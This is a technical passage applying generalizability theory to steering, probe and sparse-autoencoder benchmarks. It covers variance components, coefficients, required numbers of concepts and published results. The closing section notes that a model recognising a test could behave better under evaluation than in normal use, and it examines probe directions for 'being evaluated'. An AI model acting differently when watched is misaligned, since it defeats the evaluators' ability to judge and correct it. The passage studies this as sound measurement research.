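AxBench searches for the best steering strength separately for each method and concept, a further choice that the sum of effects leaves out. Wu and colleagues note that the best strength varies from concept to concept, so some such search is reasonable. But it means that AxBench evaluates "difference-in-means" as a direction together with a new strength search for each concept. Using one strength for all concepts is a different method, and its method-by-concept interaction would probably be larger, because any single strength will suit some concepts better than others.

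The search also adds its own error. Suppose that for some concept a low strength would average 0.8 over all possible instructions and a high strength 0.3, but the high strength happens to score better on the five instructions used for choosing. The five test responses are then all generated at the high strength and average about 0.3. Adding more test instructions would not correct this. The 0.5 loss comes from an unlucky draw of five instructions, but the variance analysis will count it as part of the interaction between method and concept. Prompting and finetuning avoid this error because they involve no such search.

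To measure it, researchers have to repeat the search with other instructions. AxBench's data already allow a rough version, because the judge has scored all ten instructions at all 14 strengths. An analyst can choose the strength on the second five instructions and test it on the first five, which gives a second score for every method and concept. The two scores will differ partly because the test instructions differ. The spread among the five scores within each half shows how much difference to expect from that alone, and any excess comes from the choice of strength.

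A study with two judges needs to run the search once for each judge. If the second judge only rates the final text, it rates responses that the first judge selected, so the first judge's preferences affect both sets of scores.

### A worked table

The variance components are simple enough to estimate by hand when there is one judge and one score per combination. The scores in this table are invented.

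| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Method A performs best on average, followed by B and then C. The order reverses completely only on concept 3, and all three methods tie on concept 4.

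The calculation starts with three mean squares, which measure how much the scores vary by method, by concept, and in ways that neither explains.

1. The method averages differ from the overall average by 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The squares of these sum to 0.08. Multiplying by the four concepts and dividing by 2, one less than the number of methods, gives 0.160.
2. The concept averages differ from the overall average by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The squares sum to 0.20. Multiplying by the three methods and dividing by 3, one less than the number of concepts, gives 0.200.
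3. For the remainder, take each score, subtract its row average and its column average, and add the overall average. Method A's values are 0.4, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.2. B's are all zero, and C's are A's with the signs reversed. The squares sum to 0.80. Dividing by 2 × 3 gives 0.133.

The method mean square is too large to use as the method component, because even three equally good methods would have different averages over four concepts. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the expected value of each mean square, where σ²(mc,e) is the combined variance of the interaction and the residual.

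| Mean square | Observed | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | 0.160 | σ²(mc,e) + 4σ²(m) |
| Concept | 0.200 | σ²(mc,e) + 3σ²(c) |
| Remainder | 0.133 | σ²(mc,e) |

Setting each observed value equal to its expected one and solving gives the components:

- Method: (0.160 − 0.133) ÷ 4 = 0.0067, or 4% of the total
- Concept: (0.200 − 0.133) ÷ 3 = 0.0222, or 14%
- Interaction with residual: 0.133, or 82%

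The three methods' averages over four concepts are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which have a variance of 0.04. Each method's scores vary from concept to concept with a variance of 0.133, so even equally good methods would be expected to have averages with a variance of 0.133 ÷ 4, or 0.033. The remaining 0.0067 is the estimated variance due to real differences between the methods.

### The two coefficients and the number of concepts

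Both coefficients divide the method component by itself plus an error term. With n(c) concepts and n(j) judges, each judge scoring every text once, the error terms are

σ²(δ) = σ²(mc)/n(c) + σ²(mj)/n(j) + σ²(mcj,e)/[n(c) × n(j)]

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(c)/n(c) + σ²(j)/n(j) + σ²(cj)/[n(c) × n(j)]

Only interactions with the method enter the relative error, σ²(δ), while the absolute error, σ²(Δ), also includes the effects of hard concepts and strict judges. The coefficients are then

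Eρ² = σ²(m)/[σ²(m) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(m)/[σ²(m) + σ²(Δ)]

The invented table has no judge terms. Its relative error is 0.133 ÷ 4 = 0.033, so Eρ² is 0.0067 ÷ 0.040 = 0.17. About a sixth of the variance in the observed differences between methods reflects real differences. Φ is slightly lower, at 0.15.

The gap between the two coefficients can be much wider. In Huebner and Lucht's invented example, differences in test item difficulty account for 56% of the variance. With four items, Eρ² is 0.86 but Φ is 0.59. A steering benchmark with equally uneven concepts could rank methods well but be a poor guide to how any of them would score on another list of concepts.

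To find how many concepts a given Eρ² requires, start from the formula for one judge and one score per combination, with σ²(mc) now including the residual:

Eρ² = σ²(m)/[σ²(m) + σ²(mc)/n]

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives σ²(mc)/n = σ²(m) × (1 − Eρ²)/Eρ², and therefore

n = [Eρ²/(1 − Eρ²)] × σ²(mc)/σ²(m)

The first factor depends only on the target. It is 4 for an Eρ² of 0.80, 9 for 0.90 and 19 for 0.95. In the invented table, the interaction is 20 times the method component, so reaching a coefficient of 0.80 takes 4 × 20 = 80 concepts and reaching 0.90 takes 180. For Φ, the concept component is added to the interaction in the numerator, so reaching 0.80 takes 94 concepts.

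This rule applies when the conclusion is limited to the judge that was used. If the judge stands for other judges, concepts can only reduce part of the error:

n = [σ²(mc) + σ²(mcj,e)/n(j)] / [σ²(m) × (1 − Eρ²)/Eρ² − σ²(mj)/n(j)]

If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of concepts is enough. In the invented table, a method-by-judge component of only 0.002 would make 0.80 unattainable with one judge.

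The method component also depends on which methods are in the study. Adding a method that hardly works increases σ²(m) and therefore Eρ², but doesn't show which of the two leading methods is better. The interaction component is likewise an average over pairs of methods. A's lead over C has a variance of 0.53 across concepts, compared with 0.13 for its lead over B. For a question about one pair, it is better to calculate the variance of that pair's difference directly.

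### Missing scores and negative estimates

The hand calculation needs a score in every cell, but steering data often have gaps. AxBench ran full finetuning on only 20 concepts. A judge may also return output that the software can't read as a score.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) handles such gaps. Software searches for the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, assuming that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution. Ordinary maximum likelihood would treat the estimated overall average as if it were known exactly, and so underestimate the variances, much as dividing by n instead of n − 1 does for a simple sample. The restricted version corrects for this. In R, the package lme4 fits such models, and its command for methods, concepts and judges with one score per combination takes this formula:

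```
score ~ 1 + (1|method) + (1|concept) + (1|judge)
  + (1|method:concept) + (1|method:judge) + (1|concept:judge)
```

Each term in brackets specifies one variance component, and the three-way interaction is included in the residual. On the complete simulated ratings from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, REML and the hand method agreed to three decimal places. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

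Data in real studies are rarely missing at random. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put 15 outcomes to eight language models in five question formats. Unusable answers were concentrated in three of the models, and Hung dropped all three because the estimator needed complete data. REML would have kept them, but it can't recover the missing answers. In a steering study, a judge is more likely to fail on incoherent text, which tends to come from methods that steer too strongly. Leaving out those failures would make these methods look better than they are. If unreadable output deserves a zero, the researcher should score it as zero and report how often this happened.

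The missing scores for full finetuning in AxBench are less of a problem, because AxBench tested that method on the first 20 concepts, chosen without regard to the results. The other methods' scores on the same 20 show whether those concepts are easier than the rest, and REML uses this to adjust the comparison. Comparing a plain average over 20 concepts with averages over 500 would leave any difference in difficulty uncorrected.

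An estimate of a variance component can also be negative, even though a variance can't. This happens when a mean square is smaller than we would expect from chance alone. If the invented table had only concepts 2, 3 and 4, the methods would keep their order, with averages of 0.47, 0.40 and 0.33. But the method mean square would be 0.013 and the remainder mean square 0.093, so the estimated method component would be (0.013 − 0.093) ÷ 3 = −0.027. The full table led to an estimate that 80 concepts were needed, but with one concept removed, it provides no evidence that the methods differ.

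Researchers usually report a negative variance component as zero. Hung also names each negative component and explains that it means the design can't tell that facet from noise, not that the facet has no effect. The timing of this replacement also matters. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* keeps negative values while solving for the remaining components and replaces them with zero only at the end. *Ask Which, Not How Good* sets them to zero when it reports shares of variance but keeps them when it calculates the error variance, because replacing them with zero would inflate it. REML in lme4 never returns a negative component; it stops at zero and warns of a "singular fit".

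### Resampling concepts

Each variance component needs an interval as well as an estimate, and one way to get the interval is to bootstrap over concepts. The analyst draws as many concepts as the study had, at random and with replacement, and repeats the whole calculation on the drawn set. Doing this a few thousand times shows how much the results depend on which concepts were in the sample. Each time a concept is drawn, the analyst must include all its scores, for every method, prompt and judge. Drawing individual responses instead would repeat Clark's fallacy. When concepts are nested in sites, as in AxBench, the analyst draws separately within each site.

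Tong and Brennan, in a research report from the University of Iowa, note that the bootstrap gives biased estimates of variance components and propose corrections. The bias can be severe with few concepts. The bootstrap treats the tested concepts as the whole population of concepts, so it takes the observed differences between method averages as the true ones. In the invented table, the resampled method component averages 0.04, six times the original estimate of 0.0067, and the resampled interaction component averages 0.10 instead of 0.133. For a draw of n concepts, the correction subtracts the resampled interaction component divided by n − 1 from the method component, and multiplies the interaction component by n/(n − 1). This raises the interaction component by 0.2% with 500 concepts, but by 14% with SteerEval's eight concepts per level in each domain.

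Brennan adds that the bootstrap has an advantage only for estimating the components' standard errors, not the components themselves. It is most useful when scores are far from normally distributed. A University of Iowa dissertation, *Estimating standard errors of estimated variance components in generalizability theory*, tested Tong and Brennan's rules on simulated data and found them adequate, with some exceptions, for normal scores and for scores with several categories. Some results differed for scores with only two categories.

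### Scores bounded at 0 and 2

AxBench scores range from 0 to 2, and many methods score close to 0. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, prompting averages 1.07 and the weakest method averages 0.008. A hard concept can lower prompting's score by a whole point but can lower the weakest method's by no more than 0.008. This counts as a method-by-concept interaction because the gap between the methods changes with the concept, even though the same method may be ahead on every one. In the invented table, the methods keep the same order on the first two concepts but the gaps differ in size, while on concept 3 the ranking reverses. A large interaction component could come mostly from either kind of change, so researchers should also count the concepts on which each pair of methods reverses order.

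Real differences can also disappear when scores cluster near the top or bottom of the scale. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports a coefficient of only 0.60 for its measure of safety calibration. The raters agreed well enough, but nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, which left little variance between models. A benchmark on which every method scores near zero will have a low coefficient for the same reason, and adding more judges won't help.

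The scores are also unevenly spaced. Stanford AIMS Lab considers it usually defensible to treat ratings as ordinary numbers when they have at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. AxBench's three ratings have three categories each, and their harmonic mean never falls between 0 and 1, so half the scale is empty. Averages over five instructions can fall in that gap, but they are still bounded.

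The alternative is an ordinal model. It assumes that each response has an underlying quality with no upper or lower limit, and that the judge gives a 1 when the quality passes one threshold and a 2 when it passes a higher one. The variance components then describe the underlying quality, and a strict judge has higher thresholds. Such a model suits the three separate ratings better than their harmonic mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends fitting an ordinal model as a check when many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale, and also publishing the distribution of scores. If the ordinal and ordinary models lead to different conclusions about whether interactions account for more variance than differences between methods, the sample size calculated from the ordinary model isn't safe to use.

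### Components that rest on a few models or judges

A study with thousands of responses may have only two judges, and its estimate of how much judges vary then depends on a single difference. The precision of a component depends on its degrees of freedom. For a single facet, these are one less than the number of levels. For an interaction, they are the product of the two facets' degrees of freedom. If the effects are normally distributed and other noise is negligible, the 95% interval for a variance is a fixed multiple of the estimate:

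| Degrees of freedom | Example | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Two judges | 0.20 times | 1,018 times |
| 2 | Three models | 0.27 times | 39 times |
| 4 | Interaction of five methods with two models | 0.36 times | 8.3 times |
| 11 | Twelve methods | 0.50 times | 2.9 times |
| 99 | 100 concepts | 0.77 times | 1.35 times |

Other noise makes the intervals wider. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives an estimate of 0.077 for how much its three models differ in severity, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. It estimates the interaction between those models and 120 learners' responses much more precisely, at 0.154 with an interval from 0.126 to 0.191. This precision helps somewhat with rankings, which depend on interactions, but a steering study with only a few methods benefits much less because it has no equivalent of the 120 responses.

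The method component is often the least precise estimate, and every coefficient depends on it. In the invented table, it has only two degrees of freedom. A standard interval for the ratio of the method component to the interaction runs from 0 to 11.5, so the number of concepts needed for an Eρ² of 0.80 could be anything from one to infinity. The estimate of 80 concepts is calculated correctly, but it is too uncertain to use for planning a study.

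*Ask Which, Not How Good* had the same difficulty with 42 systems. Its interval for the variance between systems was more than 100% of the estimate, so it reports mainly the minimum detectable difference, which doesn't use that variance:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

That interval extended only about 7% either side. For the invented table, the formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √0.067, or 0.51. With so few scores, it is more accurate to replace 1.96 with 2.45, from the t distribution, which raises the margin to 0.63. The largest difference in the table, A's lead of 0.4 over C, is smaller than that, so we can't conclude from these scores that any of the differences are real.

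A Bayesian analysis is another option for facets with few levels. It starts with a probability distribution over plausible values for each variance component and updates it with the data. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates its reliability coefficients from the whole updated distribution, so they reflect the uncertainty about every component. But with two or three judges, the result will depend heavily on the starting distribution. It is often sounder to treat the judges or models as fixed and say so in the conclusion.

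### Software

For most steering studies, lme4 is the best choice because it accepts missing cells and any mixture of crossed and nested facets. The R package gtheory (Moore, 2016) is built on lme4 and calculates Eρ² and Φ directly, but its latest listed version is from October 2016. Huebner and Lucht provide gtheory code for four common designs, and *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang) covers designs with a fixed facet. The University of Iowa distributes GENOVA, an older family of free programs for generalizability theory.

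The Python package torch_measure works on AI evaluation data, but according to AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), it handles only subjects, items and repeated trials, so it has no place for a separate judge facet. It also rejects data with an empty cell, does not yet offer REML, and replaces negative components with zero. Its bootstrap resamples subjects and keeps the items fixed, so if methods are the subjects, as on a leaderboard, the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of concepts. An analyst can avoid this by entering concepts as subjects and methods as items. The component labelled "item" is then the method component, and the analyst has to correct the bootstrap's bias and calculate Eρ² separately.

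## How much concepts, prompts and models contribute to steering scores

The most detailed published figures on these contributions come from a single steering method. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) introduced FLAS (flow-based activation steering), which trains a small network to steer the model instead of adding a fixed vector. The network takes a description of a concept as input and moves the model's activations towards that concept in several steps. It is trained once, on about 16,000 AxBench concepts, and can then steer towards concepts outside its training set.

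The team tested FLAS on Gemma-2-2B with 100 of these held-out concepts and ten Alpaca-Eval prompts per concept. As in AxBench, gpt-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 2. The team used the same steering strength for every concept, so the scores contain no error from searching for the best strength.

### Concepts and prompts in the FLAS scores

The main version of FLAS averaged 1.015. The 100 concept averages have a standard deviation of 0.241, and the ten scores within a concept have a standard deviation of 0.427 on average. Squaring these gives variances of 0.058 and 0.182.

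The first figure still contains some of the noise within concepts. The correction takes three steps:

1. The noise in an average of ten scores has a variance of 0.182 ÷ 10 = 0.018.
2. Subtracting it leaves 0.058 − 0.018 = 0.040 for real differences between concepts.
3. A single score has a variance of 0.040 + 0.182 = 0.222, so concepts account for 18% of it.

This is slightly too high, because squaring an average of standard deviations understates the average variance. Starting instead from the standard deviation of all 1,000 scores (0.495) gives a variance of 0.208 within concepts and 0.037 between them, so the between-concept share is 15%. Either way, concepts account for roughly a sixth of the variance in a single score. The share may be as low as about an eighth, because the standard deviation across all 500 held-out concepts was 0.221.

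The calculation assumes that each concept had its own ten prompts. Jin and colleagues follow AxBench's procedure, which draws new prompts for each concept, but they don't say whether they kept that part. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on the same model and similar concepts, and gave each concept its own prompts, which stay the same for every method. FLAS's evaluation probably worked the same way. If all 100 concepts shared the same ten prompts, a hard prompt would lower every concept's average equally and wouldn't add to the spread between them, so the correction would subtract too much. Even then, the concept component would be at most the uncorrected 0.058, or 22% of the variance in a single score, and the conclusion would hardly change.

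The remaining five-sixths includes the effect of prompts as well as randomness in the model's writing and in the judge's ratings. A table for one version of FLAS can't separate these.

With only one method, the concept component also mixes two things: how hard a concept is for any method, and how well it happens to suit FLAS. Jin and colleagues trained further versions on fewer concepts and tested them on the same 100. The same calculation gives very different results for these:

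| Concepts used in training | Variance between concepts | Variance within concepts | Concepts' share of a single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.109 | 0.235 | 32% |
| 1,862 | 0.126 | 0.251 | 33% |
| 5,458 | 0.067 | 0.256 | 21% |
| About 16,000 | 0.037 | 0.208 | 15% |

The versions with less training presumably steer well towards some new concepts and poorly towards others, and more training reduces these differences. So the share of variance due to concepts depends on the method's training as well as the concept list, and it can double when only the training changes.

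### Why MetaSteer's decomposition puts concepts first

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports that concepts account for most of the variance in its steering scores, with smaller contributions from the model and the judge. The analysis covers an open-ended task in which a model continues a fragment such as "I think" while being steered towards an emotion such as anger. Three judges scored the texts. The paper ranks the three sources of variance but gives no percentages and doesn't say how many concepts or models the analysis included, so the result is of little use for planning another study.

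The two results may be compatible. The FLAS figures compare variation between concepts with all the variation within a concept, whereas Jafari and colleagues compare concepts with models and judges. Concepts could easily be the largest of those three sources and still account for only a sixth of the variance in a single score.

The unit of analysis could explain the whole difference. In the FLAS data, concepts account for 15% of the variance in single scores but 64% of the variance in averages over ten prompts (0.037 out of 0.058). If Jafari and colleagues averaged over prompts first, or left unexplained variance out of the comparison, concepts would have the largest share even with data like FLAS's.

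The metrics also differ. A single zero rating makes an AxBench score zero, so small changes in a response can produce a lot of variance within a concept. The open-ended task multiplies a steering score by a coherence score, and both can take fractional values such as 0.67 and 0.78, so a slightly worse response gets a slightly lower score.

Concepts and prompts are also easier to combine in the open-ended task, where almost any emotion can follow "I think". AxBench, by contrast, pairs concepts and prompts at random. In one example from Jafari and colleagues, the model has to use scientific terms about research findings in an answer about which drawers to have for clothes. Some of these pairings are bound to work better than others, which adds to the variance within concepts.

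Finally, the FLAS figures describe one strong method, whereas Jafari and colleagues also evaluated weaker ones. If the weaker methods' scores vary as much across concepts as those of the FLAS versions with less training, including them would increase the concepts' share.

### Differences between close variants

None of this shows whether a new sample of concepts would change a ranking, which depends on the method-by-concept interaction. Jin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared altered versions of FLAS with the main one on the same 100 concepts and published a paired t value for each comparison.

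A paired t value is the average difference divided by its standard error. With 100 concepts, the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-concept differences divided by 10, so the standard deviation is 10 times the average difference divided by t. When FLAS takes one step instead of three, its score falls by an average of 0.178 with a t of 9.56, so the per-concept differences have a standard deviation of 10 × 0.178 ÷ 9.56 = 0.186.

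These differences would vary even without any interaction, because each concept's average is noisy. If the noise in the two versions were independent, the noise variance of each difference would be the sum of the two within-concept variances divided by ten. For the one-step version, this is (0.208 + 0.284) ÷ 10 = 0.049, a standard deviation of 0.22.

| Change to FLAS | Change in average score | Paired t | SD of per-concept differences | SD expected from independent noise |
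| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step instead of three | −0.178 | −9.56 | 0.186 | 0.22 |
| Two steps instead of three | −0.045 | −2.59 | 0.174 | 0.22 |
| No penalty for steering different concepts alike | −0.083 | −4.41 | 0.188 | 0.22 |
| Layer 10 instead of 20 | +0.029 | +1.22 | 0.238 | 0.21 |
| Layer 15 instead of 20 | −0.069 | −2.93 | 0.235 | 0.22 |

In the first three rows, the differences vary across concepts no more than they would from noise alone. As far as these data show, removing steps lowers the score by similar amounts on most concepts, so the one-step version would probably score lower on another sample of concepts too.

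The spread is smaller than independent noise would produce, probably because both versions answered the same prompts, so the effect of a prompt that is hard for both cancels out of the difference. This gives a rough estimate of how much prompts matter. Half the variance of the differences, multiplied by ten, is an upper limit on the variance specific to one version's responses. For the one-step version, this limit is 0.17 and the average variance within concepts is 0.25, so at least 0.07 must come from prompts that are easy or hard for both versions. In the first three rows, the prompts' estimated share of the variance within concepts ranges from 24% to 35%. For the main version, that would make the prompt component about 0.05 to 0.07, somewhat larger than the concept component of 0.037. Most of the remaining variance is probably randomness in the writing and the judging.

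Layers 10 and 20 do almost equally well on average, with a difference of only 0.029, but the per-concept differences vary more than noise would explain. After subtracting independent noise, the real differences have a standard deviation of about 0.10, or about 0.15 if the noise is as small as in the first three rows. Both figures are several times the average difference. Some concepts therefore seem to do better at layer 10 and others at layer 20, and a different list of concepts could easily reverse which layer scores higher on average.

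This evidence is only suggestive. The 95% interval for the 0.238 runs from 0.21 to 0.28, so independent noise could only just explain it. Layer 15 gives nearly the same figure, but that comparison uses the same main version and concepts, so it isn't fully independent support.

The largest spread in the set, 0.240, comes from disabling the part of the network that reads the concept's description. This spread is mostly a floor effect, because disabling that part cuts the average score to 0.109, near the bottom of the scale. The differences from the main version therefore vary across concepts about as much as the main version's own scores do.

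### Changing the prompts

In an older study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of prompts without a judge. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a trait or behaviour such as sycophancy. For each dataset, they computed a difference-in-means vector, added it at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the answer that expresses the trait. They define steerability as the slope of the line relating this shift to the vector's strength.

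The preference comes directly from the scores the model assigns to the two answer letters. The model writes no text for a judge to rate, so any variation in steerability within a dataset must come from the questions. Steerability varied a great deal, and in several datasets the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. Part of the variation came from the layout, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the training examples were balanced. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

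The order of the datasets was more stable. Tan and colleagues compared steerability with and without instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14b-chat, so concepts that were easy to steer under one set of instructions tended to be easy under another.

A change of prompts affects a comparison of methods if it favours some methods over others. Yang and colleagues tested for this by translating prompts from English into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They list 13 methods that worked reasonably well in English on Gemma-2-2B, nearly all tested on 50 concepts. When the methods are ranked by how much they raised the judge's concept rating, the correlation between English and the other languages is 0.75.

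FLAS is the main exception. It raised the rating by 1.06 in English but only 0.47 in the other languages, and fell from fifth place to twelfth. Prompting raised it by 0.96 in English and 1.03 in the other languages. A benchmark with only English prompts would rank FLAS ahead of prompting on this measure, and adding more English prompts would not reveal that the order reverses in the other four languages.

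### Changing the model

Tan and colleagues also compared their two models and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. The rank correlation between steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77 with ordinary prompts and 0.59 with the added instructions.

If steerability varies about equally across datasets on the two models, a correlation of 0.77 means that roughly three-quarters of the variance between datasets is common to both. The remaining quarter is concept-by-model interaction and noise. With 40 datasets, the correlation is fairly uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.87. It also doesn't measure differences in level. If every dataset were half as steerable on Qwen as on Llama, the correlation would be perfect, even though the choice of model would greatly affect the scores. The result is good evidence that similar concepts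 are hard to steer on both models, but it can't show that the choice of model makes little difference to a score.

Jafari and colleagues' results are more useful for levels, because they ran two methods on six models with AxBench concepts. MetaSteer, their own method, trains small changes to a model's attention weights. These are their overall scores:

| Model | Prompting | MetaSteer | MetaSteer's lead |
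| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 0.06 |

These scores aren't comparable with AxBench's. They match the harmonic mean of the three average ratings, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages the results. Averaging first hides the responses that would have scored zero, which is probably one reason prompting gets 1.05 on Gemma-2-2B here but about 0.7 in AxBench.

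The choice of model strongly affects prompting's scores but hardly affects MetaSteer's. Treating the table as a small G-study gives components of 0.047 for method, 0.022 for the method-by-model interaction, and less than 0.001 for a shared model effect, so no model in this group is easier to steer overall. Similarly, in Jin and colleagues' results, moving from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B added 0.33 to prompting's score but only 0.10 to FLAS's.

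With only two methods and six models, the estimates of these components are very imprecise. MetaSteer scored higher on all six models, so the interaction affected only the size of its lead. That could still matter, because a study using only Qwen3-4B would find the two methods almost tied, while one using only Llama-3.2-3B would find a very large gap.

### Why some concepts are harder to steer

If researchers could predict which concepts are hard to steer, they could include enough of them in a test list. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for predictors on 36 multiple-choice datasets, using difference-in-means vectors on Llama-2-7B-chat. Each dataset's vector is the average of the activation differences between paired matching and non-matching answers. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions,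 and also when the vector's direction clearly separated the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun's explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly.

Braun also built vectors from seven types of training prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions, but they performed similarly overall and tended to succeed on the same datasets. The difficulty of steering a concept therefore doesn't seem to come from the wording of the training prompts, at least on this model.

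Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied rank-1 steering, which adds a single vector at a single layer, in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* They argue instead that a concept that seems hard to steer often has a good layer and strength, but finding them takes a lot of searching. For each concept, they searched for the best combination in up to 50 trials. The best layer differed from concept to concept, and for some concepts only a narrow range of settings worked.

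Differences in activations can help narrow the search for good layers to steer in advance. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences at every layer. Layers where these differences pointed in similar directions were more likely to be good for steering. Searching with this information reduced the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score by an average of 39.8% across three model families.

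Some concepts remained difficult to steer even after a search. Robertson and colleagues measured how much a concept's direction changes from one question to another, which they call its granularity. Concepts with higher granularity tended to take longer to search (a correlation of 0.44) and to end with lower scores (−0.46). Granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the best scores.

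If Robertson and colleagues are right, benchmarks that fix the layer overstate how much concepts differ in difficulty. AxBench tunes the steering strength for each concept but not the layer. A concept whose best layer is 10 will look hard for methods that steer at layer 20, but prompting is unaffected. Part of the interaction between prompting and the vector methods could therefore come from the choice of layer. The layer results for FLAS fit this explanation, although FLAS is not a rank-1 method.

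Neither explanation shows whether concepts rank in the same order of difficulty on every model. Both predictors are computed from a model's own activations, so they could work well on two models even if the concepts that are hard to steer differ between them. Tan and colleagues' correlation between Llama and Qwen is more direct evidence, but it covers only one method on two old models.

### The components that have been measured

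The figures for the separate sources come from different studies and can't be added together:

| Source of variance | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | 0.037, about 15% of a single score | FLAS on one model |
| Prompts within a concept | Roughly 0.05 to 0.07 | Inferred from close variants of FLAS |
| Models | Close to zero | Two methods on six models |
| Concept by model | Rank correlation of 0.77 between models | One method on two models |
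| Method by model | 0.022 | Two methods on six models |
| Method by prompt language | Rank correlation of 0.75 between languages | 13 methods on one model |
| Method by concept, number of steps changed | No more than noise | FLAS with one or two steps |
| Method by concept, layer changed | Roughly 0.005 to 0.012 | FLAS at layers 10 and 20 |
| Method by concept, unlike methods | No estimate from these studies | |

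The last row matters most for a benchmark such as AxBench, which compares prompting, finetuning, SAEs and difference-in-means. The FLAS results are a poor guide to that row because all versions of FLAS share a basic design and most had the same training data, so they probably fail on similar concepts. Prompting can fail because the model doesn't follow an instruction, while an SAE can fail because its label is wrong, and there is no reason to expect both failures on the same concepts.

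SteerEval's results suggest that the interaction between method and concept can be very large when the methods are unlike each other. The average scores of its four methods on Gemma-2-9B give a method component of 0.08 and an interaction of 0.62 between method and level of concept, on its scale from 0 to 4. Most of the interaction comes from the failure of difference-in-means at level 3. SteerEval's three levels were designed to differ, so the interaction between methods and individual concepts would probably be smaller on a more uniform list. But 0.62 is more than seven times the method component, whereas the one-step version of FLAS showed no sign of an interaction.

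Estimating the missing component, the method-by-concept interaction, would not require any new text. Yang and colleagues ran 23 methods, all but one on the same 500 concepts, and gave every method the same prompts for a given concept. The individual scores from a study like this are enough to separate the interaction from the noise within concepts, both on average and for each pair of methods.

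## How much each source contributes to probe and sparse-autoencoder scores

Researchers can score a probe or an SAE by comparing its output with known labels, without generating any text, so the scores contain no error from a judge or from randomness in a model's writing. Having fewer facets makes a complete G-study easier to run, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports one. Because that study covers essentially one concept, it measures how much a score depends on the prompts that define the concept, but it can't show how results would change with other concepts.

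### Thirty-six prompt pairs for one concept

A model that recognises a test could behave better in the test than in normal use. Several groups have therefore looked for a direction in activation space that represents "being evaluated". They find the direction by applying difference-in-means to prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use, then score it on separate texts and compare scores across models.

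Many different prompts could be used to announce an evaluation, and the method has no rule for choosing one. Noël wrote six prompts that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then built a direction from each of the 36 pairs containing one of each kind. The accompanying task text was identical across prompts. The main analysis covers Qwen2.5 at four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and divides the items into four blocks.

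AUROC is the chance that a random "testing" text lies further along the direction than a random "deployment" text. A useless direction has an AUROC of 0.5. The score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in these scores. For the usual design of one prompt pair, Eρ² is 0.018 and Φ is 0.014, so less than 2% of the variance in observed differences between models reflects real differences.

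### Why more items barely help

The models' ranking changes far more between prompt pairs than between blocks of items: the model-by-prompt variance component is 13.4 times the model-by-item component. The generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) reaches only 0.021 with one prompt pair and unlimited items, compared with 0.541 with unlimited prompt pairs and the same items.

These figures are enough to work out roughly how large each error term is compared with the model component:

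| Source | Relative size | One pair, four item blocks | One pair, unlimited items | Unlimited pairs, four item blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model by prompt pair | 46 | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| Model by item block | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Three-way interaction and residual | About 33 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Eρ² | | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.541 |

Each coefficient is 1 divided by the sum of the entries above it. Unlimited items would remove the 0.85 and the 8 but leave the 46. Unlimited prompt pairs would remove the 46, and the remaining error comes from having only four blocks of items, so a design with more of both could go above 0.541. To reach 0.80, the error terms must sum to no more than 0.25. That takes at least 14 item blocks and at least 184 prompt pairs, and adding more of one cannot make up for too few of the other.

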